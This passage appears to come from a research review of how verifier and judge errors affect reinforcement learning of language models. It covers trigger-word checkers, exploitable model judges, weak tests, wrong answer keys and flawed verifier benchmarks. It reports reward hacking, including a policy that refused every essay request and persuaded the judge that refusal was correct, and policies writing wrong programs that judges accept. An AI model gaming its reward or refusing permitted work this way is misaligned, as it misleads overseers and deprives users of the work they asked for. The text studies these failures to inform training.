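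Before training, such a checker can look excellent. Suppose one wrong answer in ten contains the word by chance. The checker then has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.1, so J is 0.9, and the theory for random errors predicts steady improvement. Once every answer contains the word, the same checker has an FPR of 1 and a J of 0.

Egashira and colleagues use two measures to predict the outcome. The *initial frequency* of a trigger is the share of the untrained model's answers that contain it. Its *conditional advantage* shows whether answers with the trigger are better or worse than average according to the clean reward:

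$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here S_t is the set of answers that contain trigger t, and A* is the advantage an answer would get from an exact checker. In a group of four with one correct answer, A* is +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The trigger's conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or 0.58, if it appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, and −0.58 if it appears only in two wrong answers.

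To test these measures, the researchers chose about 60 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. They trained a separate copy of OLMo with each phrase as the trigger, for up to 300 steps. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
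| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common at the start, so the checker's initial error rate was similar in both runs, but the run with "to the result" reached a plateau while the run with "reason step by" collapsed. People write "to the result" when they add up numbers in steps, so answers with this phrase tend to be right. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the policy learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering.

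"Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage as "reason step by", but it was rarer. Correct answers without the phrase became more common, the phrase disappeared, and the policy performed about as well as with clean training. The two phrases differed in frequency by a factor of only about two, so borderline cases would be hard to predict.

A checker with fewer errors can even do more harm. In one pair of runs, the researchers compared a checker that accepts answers slightly too high or too low with one that accepts errors on only one side. If the right answer is 80 and the tolerance is 10%, the first accepts anything from 72 to 88, and the second might accept only 80 to 88. The second checker has a lower initial FPR, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. A likely reason is that a policy that can't reliably produce the exact answer gets the most reward by answering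 near the middle of the accepted range, which is the right answer for the first checker and about 84 for the second.

How consistently the checker makes the error also matters. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. When the word worked only half the time, the policies did not exploit it, and training was almost normal. This fits the comparison of rewards, because a trigger that works 80% of the time earns less reward than doing the arithmetic once the policy is right more than 80% of the time.

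The main results held across three repetitions and, in a shorter run, for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the same flaw can affect another model differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so that error didn't affect it. A checker that accepted nearly correct answers had only held the other models back, but it made this one collapse at most tolerances, probably because the model could already produce such answers.

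These experiments used one narrow arithmetic task with flaws that the researchers chose. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that these errors were injected, whereas the errors it studies were already present in a real test suite for code. Conditional advantage is hard to use in practice because it requires clean rewards for a sample of answers and some idea of which trigger to look for. Still, the experiments show that a positive J at the start of training does not rule out a collapse.

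### Model judges as the source of reward

Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on the same MBPP exercises with model judges supplying the reward. The judge saw each program and the exercise's tests, including the expected outputs, and predicted without running the code whether each test would pass. This is easier than judging a program from the task description alone. The researchers compared two Qwen3 judges, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion.

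The clean reward again came from running the tests on the held-out exercises, where the untrained policy scored 48.7%. The last three columns give differences in percentage points:

| Source of the reward | Peak | Final | Final vs clean training | Final vs own peak | Final vs untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 90.0% | 88.4% | | −1.6 | +39.7 |
| 30B judge | 87.1% | 86.9% | −1.5 | −0.2 | +38.2 |
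| 4B judge | 70.4% | 65.2% | −23.2 | −5.2 | +16.5 |

The policy trained with the 4B judge ended below clean training and below its own peak. It still ended well above the untrained model, although part of that gain may again come from learning to finish in time. Training with the 30B judge worked nearly as well as training with the tests.

With the 4B judge, the clean reward peaked at step 39 and then declined, while the judge's average score kept rising. GRPO can cause this if the judge accepts some kind of wrong program that is easier to write than a correct one. The policy then writes more programs of that kind, so the judge accepts more of the policy's programs even though fewer of them work.

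Plesner and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this happened. The judge scored programs for the training exercises, but the clean reward came from other exercises, so the policy may partly have overfit the training set. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, and the 4B judge had lower precision, which seems to point to false positives. But precision also depends on how often the policy writes correct programs, so it could be low because the policy had got worse.

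Each judge was also used in only one training run. The final scores of the four clean runs had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the 30B judge's shortfall of 1.5 points could be chance. A gap of 23 points is much harder to explain by chance. But accuracy may not be the only cause, because the two judges were different models and probably made different kinds of error. The surviving records also don't show which of two reward rules each run used. One of the rules gave some credit to any properly formatted program.

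### A more accurate judge that did worse in training

Improving a judge's accuracy before training does not always help. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in mathematics, where a verifier usually compares the policy's final answer with a reference answer. Rule-based verifiers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of correct ones on average, for example because the policy wrote 45° where the reference had π/4. They rejected more correct answers from stronger models.

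The researchers therefore let a model judge reconsider every answer that the rules had rejected. They tried a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the judge, then a version of it that they had fine-tuned for the job. On the answers rejected by the rules, fine-tuning raised the judge's TPR from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. They also tried General-Verifier, another judge of the same size that other researchers had fine-tuned. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B:

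| Verifier | Mathematics, DeepScaleR data | Mathematics, Skywork-OR1 data | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Rules | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rules and the original judge | 57.3% | | |
| Rules and its fine-tuned version | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| Rules and General-Verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

The mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks at each run's best point, so they leave out what happened later. With the fine-tuned judge on the DeepScaleR data, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 steps. GPT-4o, used as a reference check, gave the model being trained much lower scores, and that model's accuracy then collapsed. The original judge's scores stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout.

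In general science, the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge scored half a point below the untrained model. That is one question on the 198-question test, so the result is better evidence that the policy learned nothing useful than that it got worse. The policy also scored 5.5 points below the one trained with rules alone, which is a more substantial gap.

A judge's accuracy is measured on a test set, but a model in training can produce kinds of answers that the test set doesn't contain. Some judges accept answers with no content at all, and training can converge on such answers.

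Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge's flaws. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) explain this more precisely in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They multiply the rate at which the starting policy produces a given kind of worthless answer by the rate at which the judge accepts it. The product, which they call *exposure*, is the expected number of undeserved rewards at each training step. The flaw that looks most serious in a judge may have little exposure, because the policy never produces the answers that would trigger it.

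Lyu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model in 36 runs with seven judges. In 12 of the runs, the model learned to exploit a flaw, and the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. In only six of those 12 runs, that flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often. They also repeated the comparison between Huang and colleagues' two judges. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the model's ordinary answers (98% against 93%), but the model exploited it in all three runs and the original judge in only one.

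All of the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where a worthless answer that the checker accepts is often the only one in its group to earn a reward. If the checker accepts one of eight rollouts, that rollout's advantage is +2.65, but if it accepts seven, each gets only +0.38. A false positive therefore influences training far more on problems that the policy can rarely solve, which are often the ones where it most needs training.

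Exploitation was more likely in this experiment than in an ordinary run of the same size, because Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model to produce more answers of the kinds under study. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers were of these kinds. The number of answers sampled per step also matters. At the original model's rate, such an answer would appear about once every 36 steps with the 256 answers per step that Lyu and colleagues sampled, and nearly once per step with the 8,192 that Huang and colleagues sampled. The two studies used different policies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that small experiments can miss flaws that a model would find in a large training run.

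Accuracy still matters when the differences are large. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Fine-tuning a judge also doesn't always make it less useful for training. General-Verifier, a fine-tuned judge, beat the rules on all three datasets.

### Do reasoning judges hold up better?

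Reasoning judges make fewer mistakes on fixed sets of programs, so they might also be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on open-ended requests such as writing an essay. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores. Some of the Qwen3 judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

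Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually got near-maximum scores from that judge while its score from the reference judge fell. With larger non-reasoning judges, the reference score reached a higher peak and fell later, but it still fell. When the training judge was a reasoning model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, the policies' scores from both the training judge and the reference judge rose, which looks like strong evidence in favour of reasoning.

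The researchers then read more than 100 answers from the best-scoring policy, which was trained from Llama-3.1-8B. In every one, the policy refused the user's request and persuaded the judge that refusing was correct. The reference judge still accepted these refusals after several changes to its instructions, and GPT-4.1 accepted them too. On a public creative-writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5. The reference judge scored the policy much higher than the untrained model, even though the policy was much worse for a user who wants an essay.

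The advantage of reasoning judges also depended on their training. The successful judges had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning. Reasoning judges trained only to match its scores led to the same failure as non-reasoning judges, even though the 4B version agreed with the reference judge almost as well (0.85 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). A 14B non-reasoning judge that received written criteria for each request reached 0.90, slightly more than the best reasoning judge, and the policies still exploited it. Policies trained with the successful judges may therefore have learned what would fool the reference judge because those judges had learned to reason as it did.

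The policies' scores from the reference judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, apparently because the policies had learned a strategy that worked. A short trial run would not have shown the rapid rise. Initial frequency and exposure might not have revealed it either, because both rely on counting what the untrained model produces.

Code has an advantage here because persuasive text in an answer cannot change the result of running the program. Plesner and colleagues could see that the training run with the 4B judge was going wrong because they regularly ran the policy's programs on held-out exercises.

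## Do weak tests and wrong answer keys harm training?

Egashira and colleagues planted the errors in their arithmetic experiment, and a policy could exploit some of them by changing its wording. Errors that occur naturally in training data often come instead from a test suite that lacks the input needed to expose a bug, or from a wrong answer key. Such an error recurs every time its task comes up, so it doesn't average out as random errors do. But it affects only that task, and the policy can't choose its tasks. Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors of this kind either do limited harm or gradually reduce accuracy. The outcome depends largely on whether the verifier still accepts correct answers.

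### Weak tests on short exercises

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 MBPP exercises with two different rewards. Five runs used MBPP's original tests, about three per exercise. The other five used only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per exercise. Every run lasted 400 GRPO steps, and both groups used the same settings and random seeds. Zhang tested the trained models from both groups on 292 other exercises, using extra tests throughout.

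The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training but scored only 0.20 points lower on the held-out exercises. The 90% interval for that difference runs from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. Zhang had preregistered the comparison and a limit of 1.5 points for an acceptable loss.

Because the two sets of runs differ only in the tests that supply the reward, any difference in outcome comes from the tests or from chance, and the repeated runs show how large chance differences are. Registration also prevented Zhang from choosing a favourable measure afterwards. Some studies that report more harm changed more than the tests. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found that weak tests and wrong tests could make training level off early or collapse, but it introduced those tests by mixing extra problems into the training set. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) reports better results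 with generated tests than with original ones, but it selected the 3,000 training problems separately for each kind of test and changed the software that ran the programs.

The wrong rewards were concentrated on a few exercises. About half of the apparent false positives, meaning rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, came from 18 of the 250 test suites. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the model and calculated the share that failed the extra tests among those that passed the original ones. This share predicted which exercises would have such programs rewarded in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 exercises that the check flagged, 46% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the other 173.

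However, correct programs can also fail the extra tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong, with an interval of 36% to 60%. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty. One exercise asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters, but the MBPP+ reference program has a bug, so 48 of the exercise's 102 extra tests have wrong expected answers. For example, the expected answer for "Aaa" is 0 instead of 1. The experiment therefore compares a lenient suite with one that sometimes rejects correct programs, and a flawless suite might have produced a larger gap.

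The effect is small partly because weak tests still accept correct programs. Their TPR is close to 1, so J is about 1 − FPR, which is positive unless the suite accepts everything. When correct and wrong programs in a group both pass, GRPO gives them the same advantage, so it does not favour the wrong ones. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so GRPO reinforced only false positives. Even so, the share of false positives among rewarded programs stayed near 15% throughout training.

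The untrained models already made most of these mistakes. Zhang examined 11 exercises with persistent false positives. On nine of them, the untrained models' false positives gave the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. On the exercise with the most false positives, the 55 programs that the audit confirmed as wrong were all different, so the policy had not converged on a single trick.

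These results come from short exercises and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Training with either suite raised held-out scores by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so there was little improvement for bad rewards to reduce. A loss at the upper end of the interval would be about a third of that improvement. Zhang also trained two other models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, for 800 steps and found no increase in the share of groups in which only false positives earned rewards. For Llama, though, a four-point rise would probably have gone undetected.

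Weak tests may matter more for larger tasks. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,861 training tasks from real software projects, all of which had passed the usual check that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference patch. The researchers had an agent write plausible wrong patches and run the tests on them. In 30% of the tasks, a wrong patch earned full reward.

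They then trained Qwen3.5-4B in comparisons that changed only the training data. Strengthening the tests improved the model's results on held-out problems but lowered its apparent success on the training tasks. Weak tests thus inflated the training reward in both studies, but clearly harmed held-out performance only in this one. One possible reason is that this model could gain more from training. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 65.0% with the full set of improvements.

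### Can a mistake spread between tasks?

A model uses the same parameters for every task, so a reward on one task can change its behaviour on others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) argue in *Wrong the Same Way* that this can make a rewarded mistake rarer or more common, depending on how many other tasks also reward it.

Suppose a policy tends to forget about empty lists, and some of its test suites never try one. Let u be the share of tasks whose tests accept this mistake, and V the policy's overall pass rate. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, an accepted program has an average advantage of 1 − V and a rejected one has −V. The average push on the habit is then

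$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

Training reinforces a mistake if programs containing it pass the tests more often than the policy's programs do on average. If the average pass rate is 50%, a mistake that passes 80% of the test suites gets a push of +0.3 (0.8 − 0.5), and one that passes 10% gets −0.4. As training raises the average pass rate, the push on a mistake can change from positive to negative.

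This simple version assumes that the policy makes the mistake equally often on every task and that all tasks influence each other equally. If the policy makes the mistake mainly on tasks whose tests accept it, training on the other tasks does little to reduce it. Li and colleagues also found that other interactions between tasks, which the formula leaves out, were about as strong as those it includes.

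They tested the idea on a problem small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A network with about 100,000 parameters had to give the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9, choosing among 100 two-digit answers. For each product, the verifier accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. The researchers varied how many products shared the same wrong answer, which left the verifier's false positive rate unchanged. They had also trained the network beforehand to give these wrong answers occasionally. The figures are averages over ten runs:

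| | Accepted answers that are wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| After, with a different wrong answer for each product | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| After, with one wrong answer shared by all 64 | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The rise to 16.0% is not reliable, because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and their median was below the starting value. With a learning rate three times as high, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 points. At still higher rates, even a wrong answer accepted for only one product became more common. Whether wrong answers become more or less common therefore depends on the training settings, but wider sharing made the outcome worse at every learning rate where training was stable.

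Li and colleagues also gave each product its own copy of the network, so that training on one could not affect the others. The number of products sharing a wrong answer then made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the effect comes from shared parameters.

The effect also matters when deciding which tests to repair. In another experiment, the verifier accepted two wrong answers for each product, one shared by all products and one specific to that product. Removing either the shared answer or all the specific ones fixes 64 errors, but accuracy reached 98.7% after removing the shared answer and 90.9% after removing the specific ones. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew from 7.8 to 38 points. Most of the 7.8-point gap also appeared in a model without shared parameters, but parameter sharing seems to account for about 32 of the 38 points.

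These results conflict with Zhang's less than they seem to. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ from exercise to exercise, so the false positives they cause probably resemble wrong answers accepted for only one product. Neither study finds that such errors grow at moderate learning rates.

They do disagree about whether these errors should shrink. The errors fell from about 13% of accepted answers to under 3% in the multiplication experiment but stayed near 15% in Zhang's main runs. The share declined slightly in the 400-step runs with DeepSeek-Coder, but the longer runs did not confirm the decline. Li and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch.

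One possible explanation is that Zhang's models changed much less during training. Another is that the argument holds only if the same mistake appears on tasks whose tests reject it, and nobody has measured how often this happens with these test suites. A shared mistake in the multiplication experiment consists of the same two digits, whereas programs written for different exercises can have only a habit in common.

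### Answer keys taken from a model's own mistakes

A wrong answer key rejects every correct answer and rewards a particular wrong one. Shao and colleagues replaced the answer keys for mathematics problems with wrong answers generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They reported that training the same model on these keys brought its MATH-500 score within 5 points of the score from clean training. But Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were correct, for example because a problem had several valid answers.

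The researchers removed these and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys, and 8.5 and 10.0 points lower on two groups of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for presenting its answer in the required format. When they varied the share of wrong keys, the average drop in score grew from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

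A small example shows why these errors differ from random flips. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and the policy answers 12 in 30% of its attempts, 15 in 50% and something else in the rest. The table shows the error rates of different verifiers on this problem:

| Verifier | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct key, with 20% of verdicts flipped at random | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
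| Weak check that accepts both 12 and 15 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Wrong key of 15 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Wrong key of 847, which the policy never gives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With random flips, correct answers still earn more reward than wrong ones on average, so J stays positive. J also stays positive with the weak check, as it usually does with MBPP's weak tests. The wrong key of 15 makes J negative, and because the key never changes, training reinforces the same mistake each time the problem comes up. The policy can still learn sound methods from other problems with correct keys, which may be why performance falls gradually as the share of wrong keys grows.

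The policy earned 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from correct ones, because the wrong keys matched answers it already tended to give. Its output also became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

The damage was clearest when the model had several attempts at each problem. The model trained on wrong keys did slightly better than the untrained model with one attempt, but its pass@k was up to 6.1 points lower with more. Training had evidently concentrated its attempts on answers it was already likely to give, so it less often reached correct answers that the untrained model found occasionally.

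Using random numbers as answer keys did even more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score. This is surprising, because a model learns nothing from a key it never produces. Lucky matches may be the cause, since a lone rewarded rollout gets a large advantage even if its reasoning is poor, but Zhu and Kang did not test this.

Naturally occurring errors in answer keys also harmed training. BIRD is a collection of questions about databases, each with a reference query in the database language SQL. The verifier runs the policy's query and the reference query and compares the results. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected set than on the original, so wrong keys harmed large models too. An algorithm designed to correct for random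 errors did not reliably recover the loss, probably because it assumes that errors are equally likely on every problem.

Programming tests can also contain wrong answers. If a model uses the output of its own faulty program as the expected answer in a test, the test rejects correct programs and rewards programs that repeat the mistake.

### Choosing solutions for fine-tuning

In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate a fixed set of solutions, and a verifier often decides which ones to include. Its errors have more limited effects than in reinforcement learning. A correct solution that the verifier rejects is just left out of the set, whereas GRPO would train the policy to avoid it. The model also can't find and exploit the verifier's weaknesses by trial and error during training.

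In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on sets of 70,000 generated solutions, mixed with other training data. In most experiments, DeepSeek-V3 wrote both the solutions and the tests that filtered them. Using two tests per problem instead of one raised the average score on coding benchmarks by 3 points, but adding a third and fourth lowered it. Stricter filtering removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems. Many of the rejected solutions may have been correct, because 49% of a sample that failed the model-written tests passed tests written by programmers.

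Accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests usually gave better results than requiring them to pass all of them, but this depended on the quality of the tests. On one difficult benchmark, lowering the requirement to 70% reduced the score by half a point with simple tests but raised it by a point with *structured* tests. The model wrote the structured tests to cover unusual cases after seeing a candidate solution and the simple tests.

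Gureja and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose training solutions by reading them. The resulting models did about as well as one trained on solutions that passed the structured tests, and better than one trained with the simple tests, even though each judge's selections overlapped with those of the structured tests by only about a third.

Correctness still mattered. On the same problems, a model trained on solutions that passed the tests scored 3 points higher than one trained on solutions that failed. But when solutions had to pass only 60% of their tests, a model trained on a set with more hard problems scored 6 points higher than one trained on a set with more easy problems. Lenient filtering therefore probably helped because it kept both hard problems and correct solutions that faulty tests had rejected, not because wrong solutions are useful to imitate.

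## Do benchmarks measure the verification ability that matters?

Coding benchmarks such as HumanEval and SWE-bench score the code models write. For a long time, researchers who wanted to know how well models check code had to build their own test sets, and many of these were small. A 2025 review by He and colleagues cites studies that compared model judges with human experts on 363, 420 and 450 examples. The largest covered three tasks. With 150 examples per task, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 points, too wide to separate judges of similar ability.

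The complaint may still hold for readability and helpfulness, which He and colleagues mainly had in mind. Several dedicated benchmarks now exist for correctness, but some of their labels are wrong, their programs differ from those verifiers check in practice, and a verifier that scores higher does not always provide a better reward for training.

### What the benchmarks contain

The most demanding of the new sets is a test of agents as authors of verifiers. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, gave each agent a task's instructions and working environment, and asked for a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects all others. The table compares it with sets from earlier sections:

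| Benchmark | What the model judges or writes | Source of the labels | May code run? | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeJudge-Eval | Verdict on one program | Test results | No | 1,860 programs | 2024 |
| CodeJudgeBench | Choice between two programs, repairs or test cases | LiveCodeBench's tests | No | 5,352 pairs | 2025 |
| Scoring Verifiers | Ranking of five programs | Extended test suites | Yes, in the model's own tests | HumanEval and MBPP problems | 2025 |
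| TCGBench | Test suites | Verdicts of contest sites | Yes | 1,840 problems, about 37 wrong programs each | 2025 |
| C programs used by Bayer and colleagues | Whether a program has a stated property | Formal verification tools | No | 500 programs | 2026 |
| VerifierBench | Verifier programs | Labels by design, checked against existing verifiers | Yes | 222 tasks, 4,993 solutions | October 2026 |

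*Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) adds CodeRQ-Bench, which tests how well evaluators judge the reasoning behind a model's code.

### What 5% of wrong labels can do

Most of these sets take their labels from test suites, and *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) points out that test suites reveal nothing about untested inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified in which an automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Ordinary wrong patches would pass less often, because the attacker was searching for gaps in the tests.

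Suppose 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with which programs a judge finds difficult. If a is the judge's true accuracy, it agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{measured accuracy} = 0.95\,a + 0.05\,(1-a) = 0.05 + 0.9\,a$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 95%, a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 77%. The wrong labels lower all three scores and shrink the differences between them a little, but they don't change the ranking.

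The ranking may not survive if the judge and the tests miss the same faults. Take 1,000 programs, half of them correct, and a test suite whose only mistake is to pass 50 of the wrong ones:

| Judge | Mistakes on those 50 | Mistakes on the other 950 | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| Finds the faults that the tests miss | 0 | 30 | 97% | 92% |
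| Misses the same faults as the tests | 50 | 30 | 92% | 97% |

The two imperfect judges swap scores, and the worse one outscores the perfect judge. The perfect judge also looks too strict, because it accepts only 500 of the 550 programs labeled "correct". This kind of overlap is plausible, since models and test suites both often miss rare inputs.

In a benchmark of pairs, a weak test suite usually produces a pair in which both programs are wrong. A perfect judge then has no right answer to find. If 20% of the "good" programs were wrong, as Ma and colleagues found for LiveCodeBench's medium problems, a perfect judge that guessed on those pairs would score 90%. (It might do better by choosing the less faulty program.)

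Human labels have errors too. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on 2,000 answers to mathematics, logic and general reasoning questions, each paired with a reference answer. At least two people checked every label. The paper prints four of a judge's mistakes, but one is a mistake in the label. The correct answer to a geometry problem is that a quantity must be at least (1 + √5)/2. The answer under review gives the minimum as √((3 + √5)/2), which is the same number, as squaring both shows. The judge worked this out and accepted the answer, but the answer is labelled incorrect. The best judges score about 96% on this benchmark, and if 4% of the labels were wrong, a perfect judge would also score 96%.

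A formal proof establishes only the statement as written. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 flaws, including statements that are trivially true and others that cannot be proved.

Yin and colleagues made an unusual effort to find such defects before publishing their scores. They labeled each solution when they constructed it, then ran the source benchmark's own verifier on it several times and investigated every disagreement. They also removed individual checks from that verifier to see whether its result changed for any of their solutions. They dropped 45 of 267 tasks because of confirmed defects, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. They dropped 35 of those 37 because the software that reads the test output counted skipped tests as passes. They acknowledge that agreement between a label and a verifier still does not prove that either is right.

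### Balanced sets and real code

Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of correct and wrong programs. Results on them don't show how much less reliable a judge's acceptances become when correct programs are rare, or its rejections when wrong programs are rare. Suppose a judge accepts 92% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, and a developer investigates every rejection. In a balanced set of 1,000 programs, the judge rejects 440, and 400 of these (91%) are wrong. If only 3% of the programs are wrong, it rejects 102, and 24 of these are wrong. The developer would then spend most of the time on false alarms, even though the judge's balanced accuracy is 86%.

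The mix can also change which judge looks better. Yan and colleagues discarded answers until VerifyBench had exactly one correct and one wrong answer to each question. In the harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, they kept whatever mix the selection produced, which was 291 correct answers and 709 wrong ones:

| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Always rejects | 50% | 71% |
| Math-Verify, which compares answers by fixed rules | 67% | 76% |
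| GPT-4o | 93% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96% | 88% |

Math-Verify scores higher on the harder set, probably because that set contains more wrong answers. Checkers of its kind err mostly by rejecting correct answers, so they make fewer errors when fewer answers are correct. GPT-4o's 73% is only two points higher than the score for rejecting every answer.

Yan and colleagues introduced another distortion by choosing as their hard answers those on which five models had split three to two. At most three of the five can be right on any such answer, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 60% unless they change their verdicts. Their published average is 61%. The set is therefore a poor measure of those five models' ability, and it puts them at a disadvantage against judges that weren't used in the selection, such as gpt-oss-120b.

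### Fixed programs and changing generators

A fixed benchmark tests a judge on programs by the models that existed when researchers built it. Zhou and colleagues found that judges accept more of the wrong answers that stronger models write. As models improved, a judge would therefore become much less useful, but its score on a benchmark of a weak model's answers would stay the same.

None of the answers in VerifyBench-Hard come from commercial models, and 12% come from Gemma 3 1B, which has only a billion parameters. VerifierBench is much newer, but Yin and colleagues constructed its wrong solutions to represent particular kinds of failure. Judges that were good at spotting planted faults in short exercises did far worse on mistakes from real attempts, so a model's submissions might be harder to judge than VerifierBench's constructed solutions.

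Difficulty also changes, because developers give better models harder tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a result from the same study by Zhou and colleagues, in which a judge wrongly rejected 0.6% of the correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49% in the hardest quarter. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems gives an average error rate that may not match the judge's rate on either.

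During training, the generator can change within hours. Gupta and Joshi report that one process reward model, which scores each step of an answer, became less accurate as the generator learned. They think other verifiers probably lose accuracy in the same way, but they call this a hypothesis for verifiers that compare answers with a reference.

### Agent tasks, attacks and unclear requests

Most older benchmarks use short exercises or contest problems. VerifierBench has 95 tasks about calling software tools correctly, 80 in which an agent must change the state of a system, such as a customer's account, and 47 from SWE-bench Verified. Each task comes with several valid solutions as well as wrong ones, so a verifier that accepts only the expected solution cannot do well.

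None of the 19 models came close to a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra did best, accepting an average of 67% of valid solutions (TPR) and 5% of wrong ones (FPR), for a J of 0.62. Claude Opus 4.8 followed with 0.54, and the lowest-ranked model scored 0.11. Every model was better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting valid ones. On the SWE-bench tasks, their verifiers accepted an average of only 40% of the valid patches.

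In one banking task, the agent listed the tools a solution was allowed to use but left out a harmless query about a customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the verifier rejected them. In a Django task, the agent tested its verifier on a valid patch to one file but never on a valid patch to another, which the verifier would have rejected.

Verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong, caused 88% to 96% of the false rejections in the records that Yin and colleagues analysed. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the verifiers did this. If the proportion was the same in the main test, the other two thirds had an average J of about 0.9. GRPO learns nothing from a task on which every rollout fails, so a policy trained with these verifiers would get good rewards on most tasks and learn nothing from the rest. The average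 J of 0.62 does not distinguish this from a J of 0.62 on every task, which would affect training quite differently.

The benchmark also includes 798 attacks, such as solutions that fake a sign of success. On the SWE-bench tasks, the verifiers of 17 models accepted no attacks, yet their J ranged from −0.26 to 0.77. A verifier can resist every attack by rejecting everything. The SWE-bench tasks also include only 94 attacks. A verifier that accepts none of 94 independent attacks could still have a true acceptance rate as high as 3%, and a policy that samples thousands of answers per training step would have many chances to find an attack that the verifier accepts.

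Besides resisting attacks, a reviewer needs to spot vulnerabilities in ordinary code. The C programs partly test this ability, because some of the properties concern memory errors.

Benchmarks are harder to build for unclear requirements, because experts may reasonably disagree about whether a program is acceptable. He and colleagues recommend keeping the full range of expert opinions instead of reducing it to one label, and reporting a judge's results separately for cases with high and low agreement. The maintainers' criteria in FrontierCode 2.0 would suit this approach, since other maintainers might not insist on all of them.

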